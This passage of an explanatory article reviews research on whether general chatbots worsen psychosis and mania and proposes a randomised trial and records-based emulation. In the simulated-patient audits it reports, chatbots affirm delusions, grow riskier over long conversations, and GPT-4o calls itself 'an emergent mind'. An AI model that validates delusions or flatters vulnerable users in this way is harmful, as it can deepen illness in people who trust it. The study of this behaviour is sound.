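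*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial from the same institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers made a chatbot warmer or colder by adjusting the language model's internal activity. They assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Because participants did not choose how friendly their chatbot was, the trial solves part of the dose problem.

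Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of British adults and assigned some of them a warmer chatbot. Those people felt sadder when conversations ended, by about six points out of 100, and were more likely to feel that the chatbot understood them. The warmer versions were also more engaging at first, but that advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Because the sample was drawn from the general population, a harm confined to a few patients would barely affect the averages.

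None of these trials reports how a general chatbot affected people with psychosis or bipolar disorder. Researchers have mostly tested chatbots on simulated patients instead.

### Audits with simulated patients

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with symptoms of depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each simulated user also had one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief or approve a risky plan. The researchers ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and another language model rated the replies from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

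Replies were most concerning for simulated psychosis and mania, and least concerning for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They were significantly less concerning for simulated healthy users with the same aims. Replies tended to get worse as a conversation went on, especially in psychosis and mania. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

Psychiatrists and other clinicians checked a sample of the ratings. Their agreement with the software was moderate (r = 0.49), but slightly better than their agreement with each other (0.41). A high score does not necessarily mean that the chatbot behaved differently, because advice such as "trust your instincts" is harmless for a healthy user choosing a sofa but worrying for a user who thinks the neighbours are poisoning the water.

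The simulated users were also trying to provoke bad replies, so the University of Oxford says in its announcement of the study that the results do not show how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

### The same history, five chatbots

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) studied how earlier conversation affects chatbots' replies in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*. One researcher held a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 while playing "Lee", a fictional man with depression who gradually became convinced that reality was a computer simulation. The team then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, as though each model had written the chatbot's side. They then sent test messages, such as one in which Lee suggests stopping his psychiatric medication.

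Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting a delusion as true, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

| Model | Average risk score | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

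GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 without any conversation history to 2.12 with all of it. It told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness when it had no history, but described itself as "an emergent mind" when it had the full history. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more as the history grew longer. A test with a single message would therefore have made GPT-4o look safer than it is in long conversations, and would not have shown that the two safer models improved.

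Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply for most combinations of model, history and message, though the replies were largely consistent for the few combinations they repeated. Giving every model the same history makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how each model would have behaved during the first 116 turns. A model that challenged Lee at turn 10, for example, might never have ended up in such a conversation.

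*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models over 30 simulated days of emerging psychosis and found four patterns of behaviour, each harmful in a different way. Such results can go out of date quickly. Another audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), reports that one model's behaviour completely reversed between two tests two months apart, even though the researchers used the same access point both times.

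### What happens to the chatbot, not the patient

Simulations have an advantage over trials because researchers can put a chatbot through the same conversation twice and change only one message, whereas nobody can see how the same patient would have fared in the same month without a chatbot. Weilnhammer and colleagues rewrote the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation to make it safer. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were about 0.4 points less concerning on the ten-point scale than in the original conversation. This is strong evidence that one bad reply makes further bad replies more likely.

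These experiments measure how a chatbot's behaviour varies with the user. Simulations cannot test whether that behaviour changes what happens to a patient, which it must do for the chatbot to worsen an illness. One patient might believe a chatbot that confirms a delusion, another might ignore it, and a third might have become just as convinced without it. The finding about psychosis and mania is that simulated users with these illnesses get worse replies. This resembles effect modification, but the outcome is the chatbot's reply, so it does not show that real patients with these illnesses suffer more harm.

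Testing a chatbot on simulated patients shows how it responds but not how it affects people, so it is closer to analysing the contents of cannabis than to the experiments that gave volunteers THC. These tests can still identify a chatbot that deserves suspicion, and a company can reasonably fix one that encourages delusions without waiting for proof that it harmed a patient.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) tracks delusional language in simulated users as they talk to three language models. This resembles a patient outcome, but the simulated user is also a language model, and it may become more delusional because it is continuing a story in the same direction. A real patient might instead get tired, go to bed and feel less certain in the morning.

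## A study that could answer the question

Researchers have tested general chatbots on healthy volunteers and simulated patients, but not on the people psychiatrists worry about most. One way to plan a study of those people is the target-trial method, in which researchers describe the randomised trial that would answer their question, then work out which parts they can run and which they must approximate from records. According to *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026), the description should specify who is eligible, what the researchers compare, how they assign people, when follow-up starts and ends, the outcome, the effect they want to estimate and the analysis.

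The trial below is a proposal, and its planning figures are assumptions. It would enrol outpatients with a psychotic or bipolar disorder who already use a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, for at least an hour a day.

| | Trial | Approximation from records |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Help to cut down, or a chatbot that challenges false beliefs, against usual use | Patients who halve their use against those who carry on |
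| Assignment | Random | Patients' own choice, with adjustment for earlier symptoms, sleep and treatment |
| Start of follow-up | Day of assignment | First day a patient meets the entry criteria |
| Outcome over 12 months | Relapse and blinded symptom ratings | Admissions and changes of medication |
| Effect estimated | Effect of the offer, and of cutting down among those who do so because of it | Effect of cutting down |

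### Three groups for a year

Staff would offer the first group help to use their chatbot less, such as a nurse to plan their evenings with and a timer that closes the app at 11 p.m. The second group would get a version of the chatbot with extra instructions to question implausible beliefs and suggest talking to someone else. The third would use their chatbot as usual. If the second group relapsed less than the third while chatting just as much, the chatbot's replies would matter as well as the time spent with it.

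The second group's results would depend on how much the two versions differ. Researchers could not ethically give patients a deliberately sycophantic chatbot, so the usual-use group would have whatever companies currently offer. Some newer models already challenge delusions. A trial that began in 2027 could not show what GPT-4o did to patients in 2025.

Researchers would use chat logs to measure exposure, including minutes of use, time of day, purpose and model version. They would record the version because companies can change it without the patient doing anything. Pierre and colleagues report that Ms. A's account moved to GPT-5 automatically. The logs should also cover other chatbots, in case patients switch.

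A relapse would mean a psychiatric admission or a marked, lasting rise on a standard symptom scale. The people rating symptoms every three months would not know which group a patient was in. But a psychiatrist deciding whether to admit someone might know, so an independent panel should review each possible relapse after staff have removed any mention of chatbots from the notes. Hospital records would still show admissions for patients who stopped answering surveys. The researchers should record the date of each relapse, in case a chatbot only hastens relapses that would have happened anyway.

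An interview at the start of the study would help describe how patients use chatbots. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, suggest questions on how much patients use AI, why they use it, how attached they are to it, and whether it affects their beliefs, safety and daily life. The framework is not a validated scale, so it could not serve as an outcome measure.

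A study that enrolled only long-term chatbot users would miss people who relapsed soon after starting. Hansford and colleagues describe how a similar problem misled researchers studying hormone therapy. An observational study that compared women already taking it with non-users suggested that it protected against heart disease, but a later trial found that it raised the risk. When other researchers reanalysed the observational data, comparing women just starting the therapy with women who were not, they also found a higher risk.

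Random assignment would keep the proposed trial's comparison fair, but the results would apply only to people like those enrolled. Most patients in Bergson and colleagues' AI psychosis group at Vanderbilt were in a first episode, so the trial should also recruit patients as they leave hospital after a first episode. Many of them will have used a chatbot for only a short time by then.

### Why help to cut down is easier to defend

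Assigning patients to four hours of chatting a night would expose them to a suspected harm for other people's benefit. Offering them help to cut down is close to what Østergaard already advises, and they could refuse it. Patients in the usual-use group would keep using chatbots as they had chosen to before they joined.

An ethics committee might object to leaving the usual-use group alone if the researchers suspect harm. But nobody knows whether cutting down helps, and some patients who cut down may lose company they value. The researchers could give everyone the same warning about delusions and late-night use, and offer the usual-use group help after the year ends. The warning would probably shrink the difference between the groups, but withholding it would be hard to justify.

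Patients would need to be well enough to understand what they were agreeing to, so researchers should enrol them between episodes and check their consent again after a relapse. Reading the chat logs needs particular care, because some patients may have feared being spied on through a chatbot and would be agreeing to let strangers read their conversations. Staff who read messages as they arrive must be ready to respond to a suicidal one at any hour. If staff read them months later, patients need to know that nobody is monitoring the messages as they send them.

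People who have had psychosis could help judge whether such a plan would frighten patients. *Risk of major adverse cardiovascular events with aripiprazole*, a study of antipsychotics that used health records, had two advisers with lived experience on its committee.

A separate safety committee would compare admissions, suicide attempts and deaths between the groups during the trial. It would need to set rules for stopping or pausing in advance, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Five checks at the usual 5% significance level give about a 14% chance of at least one significant result when there is no difference. The committee could require very strong evidence, such as a p-value below 0.001, before ending the trial because an intervention works, but pause a group on much weaker evidence of more suicide attempts. A clinician could lift a patient's limit immediately if losing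 the chatbot caused serious distress. The analysis would still count that patient in the assigned group.

### How many patients?

Suppose 25% of patients relapse within a year with usual use, and 20% would if they cut down. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, 0.25 and 0.20, and the answer is about 1,090. Even this assumes a large effect, because cutting down would have to prevent one relapse in five.

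It also assumes that everyone who is offered help cuts down. If only 40% do, and the others' risk stays at 25%, the whole group's risk would be expected to fall by 2 percentage points instead of 5. The trial would then need more than 7,100 people per group.

The 2-point fall is the effect of the offer, which tells a health service what it would gain by making it. Dividing 2 by 0.4 gives 5 points, the effect among patients who cut down because of the offer. This is called an encouragement design, and the random offer serves as an instrument for chatbot use. (If a tenth of the usual-use group cut down without help, researchers would divide by 0.3 instead, the difference between the groups.)

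The division works only if the offer affects relapse solely through chatbot use. Regular calls from a kind nurse might prevent relapses by themselves, so the usual-use group should get just as many calls about something else. The division also widens the margin of error, so a small trial would still be imprecise. With 1,090 people per group, the margin would be about 3.6 percentage points for the effect of the offer and 9 for the effect among those who cut down.

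Researchers could enroll fewer patients if they took only those who say they would accept help cutting down on chatbot use. If 80% of them then did, the expected fall would be 4 points and the trial would need about 1,730 patients per group. But the results might not apply to patients who refuse to cut down at all, and those patients may be at greatest risk.

Testing a second intervention against the same usual-use group creates a second opportunity for a false positive. Splitting the 5% significance level equally between the two comparisons to account for this would raise the required number of participants from the original 1,090 to about 1,320 in each of the three groups.

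A German trial gives an idea of how hard it would be to find these patients. *The ILIA study* describes this 12-month randomised trial, in which eight psychiatric hospitals are testing an app that monitors people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder for signs of relapse. According to *Implementation strategies for digital relapse prevention in schizophrenia*, the trial enrolled 115 patients between September 2024 and July 2025, slightly more than its target of 110.

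The German hospitals recruited about 14 patients each. At that pace, a study with two groups of 1,090 patients would need about 150 hospitals, and one with two groups of 7,100 would need nearly a thousand. The German hospitals might have recruited faster with a higher target, but they did not have to find patients who used a chatbot for an hour a day.

### A parallel trial in people without an illness

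A trial of patients alone could show that cutting down on chatbot use helps them, but not that it helps them more than it helps other people. To estimate that difference, researchers would need to run the same trial among people who use chatbots just as much but have no mental illness. Healthy people cannot relapse, so both trials would need to measure the same outcome, such as an emergency visit or admission for a psychiatric problem.

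The researchers should choose between the risk ratio and the risk difference before they see any results, because the two can lead to different conclusions. The risk difference is the better choice for a clinic deciding whom to help.

The difference in risk is also easier to estimate than the risk ratio. Suppose cutting down reduces healthy people's risk of an emergency from 1% to 0.8%. With 1,090 healthy people in each group, about 11 would have an emergency with usual use and about 9 after cutting down. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio would run from about 0.3 to 1.9, while the margin of error for the difference would be only 0.8 percentage points.

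In a group with a 1% risk, the risk can fall by at most one percentage point, so almost any substantial benefit to patients would count as effect modification. Symptom ratings would be more informative if the researchers chose a scale on which healthy people could also get noticeably better or worse. With two groups of patients and two of healthy people, each with 1,090 people, the trials could reliably detect a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations between the offer's effect on patients and its effect on healthy people.

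### Approximating the trial with records

If nobody will pay for a trial this large, researchers could use hospital records and chat logs that patients agree to share. *Evaluating the effectiveness of sociotherapy following psychiatric hospitalization*, a German study protocol, describes an ideal trial of a support service and a version that uses insurance records. The ideal trial would exclude anyone who had ever received the service, while the other excludes only people who received it in the previous 365 days.

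Chatbot researchers would face a harder problem, because they could not tell at the start of follow-up who would later cut down. Suppose a harmless chatbot has 1,000 heavy users, and 500 of them would halve their use after three months if they had not relapsed by then. In each group of 500, 50 people relapse in the first three months and another 50 in the following nine, so the true risk of relapse over the year is 20% in both groups.

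A researcher who looks back at the end of the year will count 450 people who cut down, of whom 50 (11%) relapsed. Of the other 550, 150 (27%) relapsed, including the 50 who relapsed before they had a chance to cut down. Cutting down seems to prevent more than half of relapses, although it has no effect. The error arises because people could join the first group only after three months without a relapse, a period that epidemiologists call immortal time.

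Hansford and colleagues suggest copying each patient so that everyone starts in both groups. For the first three months, all 1,000 patients count towards both, and 100 relapse. After that, those who cut down count only in one group and those who carry on count only in the other. Each of the 450 people left in a group counts twice, to replace the 450 who no longer count in it, so the group's 50 later relapses count as 100. Both groups end with 200 relapses per 1,000, the correct 20%.

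These mistakes are common. Hansford and colleagues cite a review of 200 observational studies of drugs, over 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned starting points. In research on a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, an analysis that included immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which suggests a large benefit. A better design gave 1.12, which was compatible with the actual trial's result.

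Unmeasured confounders would remain. For example, a patient who cuts down on chatbot use may have a sister who stays in the evenings and also makes sure the patient takes any medication. Researchers should register their analysis in advance, as in the antipsychotic study, to limit their freedom to choose a convenient one. They could report the study using the 21-item checklist in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*.

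Hospital records also lack much of the information needed. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) suggest that hospitals ask new patients about their AI use and enrol them in long-term studies. Symptoms might also become easier to extract from existing data. Cardiff University's *New AI system to transform symptom measurement in psychosis research* (2026) describes a £1.2 million project to characterise psychotic symptoms automatically, using data from more than 8,000 research participants.

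### An emulated trial of AI and depression

The team whose survey linked daily AI use with depression has already tried the target-trial method. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used three waves of an American survey, from June 2024 to January 2025, to compare people who used generative AI at least several times a week with everyone else. At follow-up, the frequent users' depression scores on the PHQ-9 were 0.18 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher.

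This is evidence against a large average effect on depression. The researchers, quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, say earlier findings from one-off surveys "may have arisen from confounding". But only 16.3% of the original 19,099 participants returned for follow-up, so dropout could have distorted the result.

The study is less reassuring about people who are already ill. Perlis and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect varied between people (p = 0.81), but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out harm to vulnerable users. If AI raised depression scores by five points in one in ten frequent users and did not affect the rest, their average would rise by only half a point, which is within the confidence interval. The study also did not measure psychosis or mania.

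### Testing for effects that should not exist

Negative controls can reveal some of the bias that remains in a study using records. Researchers repeat the analysis with an outcome that the exposure cannot plausibly affect, or an exposure that cannot plausibly affect the outcome. If an association still appears, something other than a causal effect is probably producing it.

Hospital treatment for smoking-related lung disease would be a suitable outcome. Using a chatbot for a few months will not cause the disease, but poverty and heavy smoking make it more common, and rates of both may differ between heavy and light chatbot users. If heavy users were treated for it at 1.4 times the rate of light users after all the adjustments, the researchers should suspect that the groups still differed in ways that affect relapse.

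The lung disease test would probably miss a patient who is just becoming manic. To check for this, researchers could use a control exposure, such as how often patients open a weather app between midnight and 5 a.m. Restless people who cannot sleep will probably check many apps more often, but checking the weather is very unlikely to cause a relapse. If weather checks predicted relapse about as strongly as night-time chatbot use did, lost sleep or an emerging relapse would probably explain both links. If they did not, sleeplessness would be a less likely explanation for the chatbot link, but something like loneliness could still explain it, since loneliness might lead people to open a chatbot but not a weather app.

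### Access to the logs

Chatbot companies hold the best records of use, and Matias and Epps complain that OpenAI is withholding the resource that would help researchers most. European law may soon change this. In August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT would come under the strictest tier of the EU's rules for online services. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, and must then assess and reduce risks, including those to users' mental wellbeing.

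The same law lets approved researchers request non-public data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) says applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and make their results freely available. A national regulator has 80 working days to send the company a formal request or explain why it will not, but it can extend this deadline. Researchers may have to analyse the data in a secure system without taking copies.

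It is unclear whether these rules cover the conversations that matter here. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine but calls it a "hybrid service", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the rules should cover a request for a list of election candidates but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. A delusional conversation in which ChatGPT never searches the web could also fall outside the rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

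Researchers should also expect delays in getting data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a pilot programme and meetings with platforms, reports that companies were reluctant to share data directly. It also describes a circular problem in which researchers need data to win grants but need grants to support a long application for data. One platform proposed that researchers state their hypotheses and let the company test them. Outsiders then couldn't check, for example, whether the model had changed halfway through the study.

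Even complete logs would not show who had been in hospital, so researchers would have to link the logs to health records with each patient's consent. Removing names would not make the conversations anonymous. Ms. A had worked on language models and was grieving for a brother who had been a software engineer, and anyone who knew her could recognise her from those details. Logs also contain details about relatives and friends who have not agreed to take part. A hospital could reduce the risk by using software to extract how long and when each patient used the chatbot, the model version and any signs of delusional thinking, and sharing only those results with outside researchers.

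### Funding and the closest existing study

OpenAI offered up to $2 million in total through *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), which attracted more than 1,000 applications. Matias and Epps note that individual grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024. If the proposed trial cost $3,000 per patient, two groups of 1,090 patients each would cost about $6.5 million.

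OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) describes a larger programme that offers $5 million for research on people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. OpenAI encourages the researchers to publish their findings but does not require it. The funder of a trial of chatbot harm should require publication.

The charity Wellcome is funding 14 projects on generative AI for anxiety, depression and psychosis. Most of those listed in Neuromatch's *Funded teams & projects* are tools for screening patients, measuring symptoms or supporting staff, and none appears from its title to test whether ordinary chatbots make patients worse. In Neuromatch's *Kick-off Meeting* (2026), one team warns that AI is changing so fast that an evaluation may be irrelevant by the time it is finished. A trial that takes a year to recruit patients and another to follow them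 would have the same problem, which is a reason to test a lasting feature, such as whether the chatbot challenges false beliefs, rather than one company's latest model.

The UCSF and Stanford study of chat logs and treatment records comes closest to the proposal. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González describes a plan to analyse how patients already use chatbots, but does not mention assigning anyone to use them differently. If the logs and records are detailed enough, the researchers could emulate the trial and find out how many patients use a chatbot heavily enough to take part in a real trial.
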